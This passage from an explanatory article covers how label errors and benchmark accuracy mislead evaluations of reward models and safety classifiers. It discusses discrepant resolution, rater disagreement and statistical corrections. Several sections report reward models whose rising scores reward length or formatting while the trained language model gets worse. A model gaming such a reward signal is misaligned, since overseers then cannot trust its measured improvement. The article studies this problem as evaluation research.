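| 30% | 0.60 | 0.41 | 75% | 0.12 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |

McFadden's R² detects the damage at 30%, but barely at 10%. The last column weakens Wu's conclusion that accuracy cannot reveal bad labels. Developers usually take their training and test pairs from the same annotators, so careless labelling would lower the measured accuracy too. But they couldn't tell from an accuracy of 60% whether the annotators had been careless or the responses in each pair were close in quality.

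Random swaps may also understate the problem, because real annotators probably make more of their mistakes on pairs with similar scores. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the reward signal almost disappeared, whereas swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

To see the effect on a model's output, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model select the response it scored highest. A reward model trained on unswapped labels then scored the selected responses. When half of the labels were swapped in training, selecting from more responses did not improve these scores, although the faulty model's own scores kept rising. Its scores depended partly on response length, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Because the selected responses were scored by a reward model trained on the same data, the results do not show directly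 what people would have preferred.

### Does accuracy predict results after training?

The answer depends on how the developer uses the reward model. The simplest use is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses to questions from seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The average quality of the chosen responses correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores.

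Reinforcement learning is a harder test because it changes the language model itself. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train a language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models helped little because their base model differed from that of the language model being trained. Results were also worse when the reward model had been trained on different kinds of prompts. The researchers therefore recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

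Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the score gaps. Malik and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Noam Razin and others that how much a reward model's scores vary across a language model's responses affects how well training works. A reward model could rank every pair correctly but provide too weak a signal to learn from. This is another reason to examine the fit or the score gaps as well as the accuracy.

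Lai and colleagues give a striking example with two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing. Their accuracies are almost identical:

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| RewardBench 2, as pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Right choice, wrong reason (HelpSteer3) | 40.0% | 59.0% |

They used each reward model to train the same language model, Qwen3-8B. Rewards rose steadily in both cases, but the language model improved with Qwen3-14B as its judge and got much worse with RRM-32B. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the reasons behind the choices, shown in the last row as a share of correct choices. A reward model that prefers the better response because of its bullet points will teach a language model to write bullet points. They propose counting a choice as correct only if the reasoning is sound too. (Gemini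 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and judged whether other models' reasons matched, so the measure may favour models that argue as it does.)

Across all the reward models, accuracy on the three benchmarks correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained language models' performance, compared with 0.92 to 0.96 for the stricter measure. The published figures are consistent with a comparison of seven reward models, and RRM-32B accounts for most of the contrast. Without it, the correlation for accuracy on HelpSteer3 rises from 0.37 to 0.81, while the correlation for the stricter measure falls from 0.95 to 0.90. On the other two benchmarks, the correlation for accuracy rises to about 0.65. Accuracy therefore helped to predict the results for six of the models but failed to predict the result for RRM-32B. Seven models are too few to establish how often such a failure occurs.

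*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the language model it trains. It reports that its scores, which measure how well reward models follow individual users' preferences, predict best-of-N and PPO results better than other benchmarks do.

The choice of reward model also matters when developers use one to evaluate language models. Li and colleagues ranked the same 18 language models on everyday questions with two reward models, one trained on more than five million human preferences and the other a public model that agreed with people less often. The rankings had a correlation of only 0.25. The correlations were between 0.84 and 0.99 in coding, mathematics and specialist knowledge, where the researchers also used benchmark questions with known answers.

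## When the human labels are wrong

So far, we have assumed that every reference label in the running example is correct. But raters make mistakes, and when harm is rare, even a low error rate can produce more wrong "harmful" labels than right ones.

Suppose raters label all 100,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful. They miss 10% of the harmful ones and wrongly mark 1% of the harmless ones as harmful.

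| | Raters say harmful | Raters say harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 900 | 100 |
| Truly harmless | 990 | 98,010 |

The raters give 1,890 "harmful" labels, and 990 of these, or 52%, are wrong. Only about one in a thousand "harmless" labels is wrong.

A perfect detector flags exactly the 1,000 harmful conversations. Judged by these labels, it seems to miss 990 cases and raise 100 false alarms, so its apparent recall is 900 / 1,890, or 0.48. The next table compares true and apparent scores, assuming the detectors' errors are independent of the raters'.

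| | Perfect detector, apparent | A, true | A, apparent | B, true | B, apparent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| False-positive rate | 0.10% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 0.10% | 0.15% |
| Precision | 90% | 31.3% | 28.8% | 83.5% | 75.3% |
| Informedness | 0.475 | 0.88 | 0.418 | 0.499 | 0.237 |
| MCC | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
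| McFadden | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.16 |

The McFadden values again come from a logistic regression on the flag. Without that refitting, a perfect detector that returned probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 would have a value of minus infinity.

Almost all the lost recall comes from conversations the raters wrongly marked as harmful, because a good detector correctly doesn't flag them. Harmful conversations the raters missed lower apparent precision instead. If the raters missed 10% of harmful conversations but marked none wrongly, the perfect detector would have an apparent recall of 100% and an apparent precision of 90%.

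On an enriched sample, the same raters' errors cause a different problem by inflating the detector's apparent false-positive rate. With 500 harmful and 500 harmless conversations, the raters give 455 "harmful" labels, 5 of them wrong, and 545 "harmless" labels, 50 of them wrong. The perfect detector's apparent recall is now 0.99, but its apparent false-positive rate is 9.2%. An evaluator who used these rates to calculate precision at a 1% base rate would conclude that only 10% of the perfect detector's flags were right. Taking recall from the enriched sample and the false-positive rate from random traffic gives a precision of 91%.

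### Why informedness shrinks by a constant factor

The effect on informedness has a simple form if the raters' chance of error depends only on whether a case is truly harmful. The cases with a "harmful" label are then a mixture of 47.6% harmful and 52.4% harmless ones, and the detector treats each part as it treats any other case of that class:

apparent recall = 0.476 × recall + 0.524 × false-positive rate

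apparent false-positive rate = 0.001 × recall + 0.999 × false-positive rate

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

apparent informedness = (0.476 − 0.001) × informedness = 0.475 × informedness.

The factor is the share of "harmful" labels that are right minus the share of "harmless" labels that are wrong, which is the raters' own markedness. It is the same for every detector tested on these labels, so it preserves the detectors' order and the ratios between their scores. The scores themselves still depend on the quality of the labels, so an apparent informedness of 0.42 could result from a poor detector or from poor labels.

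Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved the related result for balanced error (one minus balanced accuracy) and AUROC. If α is the share of "harmful" labels that are wrong and β the share of "harmless" labels that are wrong,

apparent AUROC = (1 − α − β) × AUROC + (α + β) / 2.

Detector A's AUROC of 0.94 would appear as 0.71, and a perfect detector's as 0.74. The researchers credit a 1998 paper by Avrim Blum and Tom Mitchell with the result on balanced error when labeling mistakes depend only on the true class. The researchers' own version also covers other kinds of contamination, such as treating unreviewed cases as harmless.

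Experiments tested the theory by training classifiers on data with some labels flipped, then measuring their error against correct labels. On handwritten digits, flipping 20% of positive and 40% of negative labels raised balanced error only from 3.6% to 4.1%. On a smaller set of emails, it rose from 6.9% to 10.5%. The theory describes what happens with unlimited data, and wrong labels increase the amount of data needed to approach that result. The flips were also random within each class, so the experiments satisfied the theory's main assumption by design.

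### Measures without that protection

MCC also shrinks by a constant factor, 0.65 in this example, as long as every detector is tested on the same labelled sample. The factor differs between detectors if the evaluator rebalances the sample afterwards, for instance by keeping equal numbers of "harmful" and "harmless" labels, because each detector's flag rate then changes by a different proportion. Informedness still shrinks by a constant factor after rebalancing. Menon and colleagues prove that, among weighted sums of the miss rate and the false-positive rate, only those with equal weights behave this way under every contamination they consider.

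Accuracy still ranks detectors in the correct order if raters make both kinds of error at the same rate. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) notes that this is no longer guaranteed when the rates differ. If raters missed half the harmful conversations and wrongly marked 1% of the harmless ones, only 251 of B's 599 flags would match a "harmful" label. B would look less accurate than a detector that never flags anything, although it is actually more accurate.

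Label errors can shrink kappa by different factors for different classifiers. In the table, A keeps 73% of its true kappa and B only 57%, which nearly closes the gap between them. If the raters wrongly marked 5% of harmless conversations as harmful instead of 1%, the true order would reverse on both kappa and McFadden's R². A would lead on kappa by 0.18 to 0.13, and B would lead on McFadden's R² by 0.044 to 0.043.

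When a human label is wrong, log loss penalizes a correct prediction more the more confident it is. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, explain this by adding together the losses a prediction would receive under the two possible labels. For a simple count of errors, the sum is always one, so wrong labels add the same amount to every detector's balanced error. For log loss, the sum depends on the prediction: it is 1.39 at a probability of 50% and 4.62 at 99%. Wrong labels therefore add a term that differs between detectors, so the detector with the lowest loss on the faulty labels may not have the lowest loss on correct ones.

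### Ambiguous cases and copied mistakes

Raters' errors are seldom random within a class. Raters are unsure how to label conversations such as jokes about violence or questions about drug doses, and the same conversations are hard for detectors to classify.

Suppose 1,980 of the harmless conversations are borderline, and these are exactly the ones A wrongly flags. Each rater marks half of them as harmful and marks no other harmless conversations, so each rater still makes 990 false marks. A and each rater now agree that 1,800 conversations are harmful, but 990 of these are harmless.

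| | A, true | A, apparent | Perfect detector, apparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Precision | 31.3% | 62.5% | 90% |
| Informedness | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.475 |
| Kappa | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Detector A looks better than it is, and it scores higher on recall, informedness and kappa than a detector that makes no mistakes. Whether a rater wrongly marks a harmless conversation as harmful now depends on a feature that A also responds to, so the constant factor no longer applies.

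Training a detector on the same raters' labels encourages it to repeat their errors. In the extreme case, it learns to reproduce every label, so its recall, kappa and McFadden's R² against those labels are all 1. Yet more than half its flags are false alarms, and it misses 10% of the harmful cases. Keeping the test cases out of training does not help if the same people labelled both sets.

Comparisons between detectors are safest when the detectors' errors correlate about equally with the raters' errors. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* reports a simulation in which an imperfect reference usually had little effect on the difference in sensitivity or specificity between two medical tests. Strong bias arose only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's and the other test's were not. An evaluator may face this bias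 when comparing an in-house detector trained on the raters' labels with one from an outside supplier. The bias was larger when the tests were compared using odds ratios, even when the errors were unrelated.

For detectors that return scores, maximising AUROC on faulty labels can still lead to the right ranking, given enough data. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves this for a broad range of errors that vary from case to case, under which the cases most likely to be harmful are still the most likely to be labelled harmful. In the borderline example, the best score would put harmful conversations first, borderline ones next and ordinary ones last, which also separates harmful from harmless correctly. But this result concerns the best possible score, and evaluators usually have to choose between imperfect detectors.

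### Mistakes and real disagreement

Some labels are wrong because a rater misread the message or clicked the wrong button. When two raters understand a message the same way but disagree about whether it is harmful, both may be applying a reasonable definition. Asking raters to relabel the message with the written policy in front of them helps distinguish these cases, because mistakes tend to disappear on a second reading while disagreements over the definition persist.

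Sometimes the labels measure something other than what the detector has to detect. *TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar, 2026) presents a dataset for detecting when a telephone speaker has finished a turn. The original rule labelled any pause inside a transcript segment as "unfinished". In a blind listening test, these labels matched the listener's judgement only 44.4% of the time. The listener judged whether the sentence was complete, whereas the rule depended on where a transcriber had divided the text. The same could happen in a safety test if raters judge whether a message is offensive but the detector has to find requests for dangerous help.

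Narrower questions may leave less room for such differences. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of national security risks, pairs each prompt with one to seven yes/no questions written for it. LLM judges answer them, and the majority decides. The questions make the criteria explicit, but a majority vote cannot remove mistakes that the judges share.

If raters still disagree after the policy is clear, a single label hides their disagreement. When 60% of competent raters would call a conversation harmful, a probability of 0.60 is a good prediction, but neither a "harmful" nor a "not harmful" label would show that. Evaluators can keep every rater's vote, compare the detector's probabilities with the vote shares, and report results separately for unanimous and disputed cases. Disagreement limits the score that even an ideal model can reach, as it does with preference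 pairs.

### HaloGuard's review of its own failures

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on two open-weight prompt classifiers from Astroware AI, attributes most of the classifiers' apparent misses to wrong labels. The developers reviewed 1,420 failures on English safety benchmarks against their "constitution", the written policy they had also used in generating the training data.

The reviewers attributed 731 failures to wrong benchmark labels and 648 to the classifiers, and left 41 as ambiguous. They judged 77% of apparent misses to be label errors, compared with 3% of apparent false alarms. The published percentages imply about 930 apparent misses and 490 apparent false alarms. Correcting the labels lowered the smaller classifier's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and raised its F1 from 0.909 to 0.953.

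The developers attribute this to cautious annotators, who label borderline prompts as harmful. Some of their examples are convincing, such as a request for "a plan for world domination". The 3% figure suggests that the reviewer didn't simply side with the classifier, since such a reviewer would also have excused many of its false alarms.

But the same pattern would appear if the constitution defined harm more narrowly than the benchmarks do. The report says that its classifier is right to give a bare insult a score near zero, because the user is not asking for harmful help. For a service meant to block abuse, that score would be a miss. The 77% therefore probably includes differences in definition as well as mistakes. It also comes from the developer's own review, under its own policy. In every case reviewed, the classifier had disagreed with the benchmark, so anyone who saw the benchmark's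 label could work out the classifier's answer.

### Why correcting only the failures raises the score

The developers call their corrected figures conservative because they did not review every failure and still count the unreviewed ones as errors. But they did not check the successes, and in some of those the classifier and the benchmark may be wrong in the same way. Because they reviewed only failures, their corrections could raise measured accuracy but not lower it.

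In medical testing this practice is called discrepant resolution. The size of the bias depends on whether the detector and the raters share their errors. Suppose an infallible expert settles every disagreement between A and the raters:

| | True value | Before the expert's corrections | After the corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, unrelated errors | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Precision, unrelated errors | 31.3% | 28.8% | 31.9% |
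| Recall, shared borderline errors | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Precision, shared borderline errors | 31.3% | 62.5% | 65.6% |

When the errors are unrelated, the corrections bring the scores to slightly above their true values. About 20 harmless conversations that A and the raters both labeled harmful still count as catches, and 10 harmful ones that both missed still count as harmless. When the errors are shared, 990 wrong labels are among the agreements, which the expert never reviews, and the corrected precision is more than twice the true value. The detector that copies the raters never disagrees with them, so the expert reviews none of its labels and it keeps its perfect score.

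The FDA, the US agency that regulates medical tests, advises against discrepant resolution in its 2007 guidance on diagnostic studies. It knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by resolving only the cases where the test and the reference disagree, even with a fully reliable expert or test. The systematic review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* also reports that researchers typically advise against the method because it gives biased estimates.

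Re-reading failures still helps show what went wrong. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infected joints, investigates the disagreements and reports the findings, but leaves the main performance figures unchanged. HaloGuard's true miss rate may well be below 9.5%, but the review cannot establish that it is 3.1%.

### More raters, and second readings

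If three raters label every conversation independently and the majority decides, labelling costs three times as much, but the miss rate falls from 10% to 2.8% and the false-mark rate from 1% to 0.03%. Only 3% of "harmful" labels are then wrong, and a perfect detector's apparent recall rises from 0.48 to 0.97.

A quicker option is to have a second rater read every conversation that the first marked harmful, whatever the detector said about it. This adds only 1,890 readings to the original 100,000. If a conversation is labeled harmful only when both raters agree, about 820 "harmful" labels remain, of which 10 are wrong, and a perfect detector's apparent recall is 99%. But this process misses 19% of the harmful conversations, so the detector's apparent precision falls from 90% to 81%. The second rater should also get some conversations labeled harmless, since someone who knows that every case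 has already been marked harmful may be inclined to agree.

Adding raters does little to reduce false marks in borderline cases. If each rater has a 50% chance of marking a borderline conversation, a majority of three also has a 50% chance, so 990 false marks remain. Clarifying the policy would help more than adding raters.

### Blind adjudication of agreements and disagreements

The FDA says that unbiased estimates require checking at least some agreements, as well as the disagreements, against a reliable reference. For a safety detector, this means experts review a shuffled mix of cases where the detector and the original label agree and cases where they disagree, without seeing either answer. Each case needs a known chance of selection, as in any weighted sample.

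Checking the cases that both the detector and the raters call harmful takes little work and can help show whether their errors are related. In the borderline example, 55 of every 100 such cases would be harmless, compared with two or three if the errors were unrelated.

Checking the cases that both A and the raters call harmless takes far more work. In a random sample of 10,000 conversations, they would agree that about 9,606 were harmless. Suppose the experts read 600 of these and find no harm. The upper Wilson limit is 0.64%, so the rest could still include about 60 harmful conversations, and A's recall could be as low as 0.56. To lower that limit to 10 missed conversations, the experts would have to read about 3,700 and find no harm in any of them.

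Santhoshkumar used a similar weighting to estimate the accuracy of his final labels, which came from an audio language model. They matched the listener's labels 99.3% of the time when two sources of evidence about the speaker's turn agreed, and 93.5% when the sources conflicted. Weighting these figures by how common each situation was gives 97.1%, which he treats as an approximate ceiling for a detector's accuracy. The estimate depends on 197 recordings and one listener. He corrected three of the listener's labels where all seven candidate models disagreed with them. Since he re-examined only those disagreements, the corrections are a small case of discrepant resolution.

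The FDA also warns against a reference procedure that uses the result of the test under evaluation. An evaluator makes this mistake by giving a second reading only to conversations the detector flagged, or by showing raters the detector's score before they decide.

### Agreement between people as a comparison

Evaluators often compare how well a detector agrees with people to how well people agree with one another. In the running example, if the raters' errors are unrelated, two of them would have a kappa of 0.42 with each other, while a perfect detector would have a kappa of 0.62 with either one. The kappa between the raters is lower because both of them make mistakes, while the detector makes none. A detector that agrees with people only as well as they agree with one another can therefore still have room to improve.

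A detector isn't necessarily better than human raters just because its kappa with them is higher than their kappa with each other. In the borderline example, two raters have a kappa of 0.68 with each other because they hesitate over the same conversations. Detector A has a kappa of 0.75 with each of them, although more than two-thirds of its flags are false alarms. Comparing the detector with the raters requires a reference from outside the group, such as the experts' blind readings.

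### Correcting for known error rates

If the raters' error rates are known, an evaluator can treat the raters as another detector and estimate the true base rate with the Rogan–Gladen correction. Here the estimate is (1.89% − 1%) / 0.89, or 1%. Dividing A's apparent informedness of 0.418 by the factor of 0.475 then gives its true value, 0.88. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) gives formulas that recover sensitivity and specificity separately.

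Like the base-rate estimate, the corrected informedness depends heavily on the assumed false-positive rate. If the evaluator assumed that the raters wrongly marked 0.9% of harmless conversations as harmful instead of 1%, A's corrected informedness would be 0.79, and at 1.1% it would be 0.99.

*The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of an AI tool that reads head scans, addresses this uncertainty by testing a range of assumptions about the human labels' accuracy. The researchers had kept only the readers' consensus, so they could not measure how often the readers disagreed. They recomputed the tool's accuracy using assumed sensitivities from 0.95 to 0.99 and specificities from 0.97 to 0.999 for the consensus. They then repeated this for 50,000 randomly drawn pairs of sensitivity and specificity, discarding pairs that implied negative numbers of patients.

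Menon and colleagues show how to estimate the raters' error rates from the labels themselves. A flexible model predicts the probability that a case will be labeled "harmful". If some cases are certainly harmful and others certainly harmless, the predictions in the running example should range from 1% to 90%. The lowest prediction is the rate at which raters label harmless cases harmful (1%), and the gap between the highest prediction and 100% is the rate at which they label harmful cases harmless (10%). This method fails if raters make their mistakes on borderline cases, because the lowest prediction would then be close to zero, wrongly suggesting that raters labeled no harmless cases harmful.

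### Latent-class models

Latent-class models estimate the raters' error rates without trusted labels. They assume that each case belongs to a hidden class, harmful or harmless, and that raters err independently within each class. Three raters can produce eight patterns of yes/no labels, which give seven independent frequencies. That is just enough to solve for the model's seven unknowns, which are the base rate and two error rates for each rater. Two raters are too few because they provide only three independent frequencies for five unknowns.

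Without expert readings, the answer depends on an assumption that may not be testable from the data. In the borderline example, a two-class model would reproduce the pattern frequencies from three raters exactly, but it would estimate a base rate of 2.3% when the true one is 1%. It would also estimate that the raters missed 25% of harmful cases and almost never made false marks, because it would count many of the borderline conversations as harmful. The FDA warns that different models can fit equally well and give very different estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and it recommends reporting results for a range of models and assumptions.
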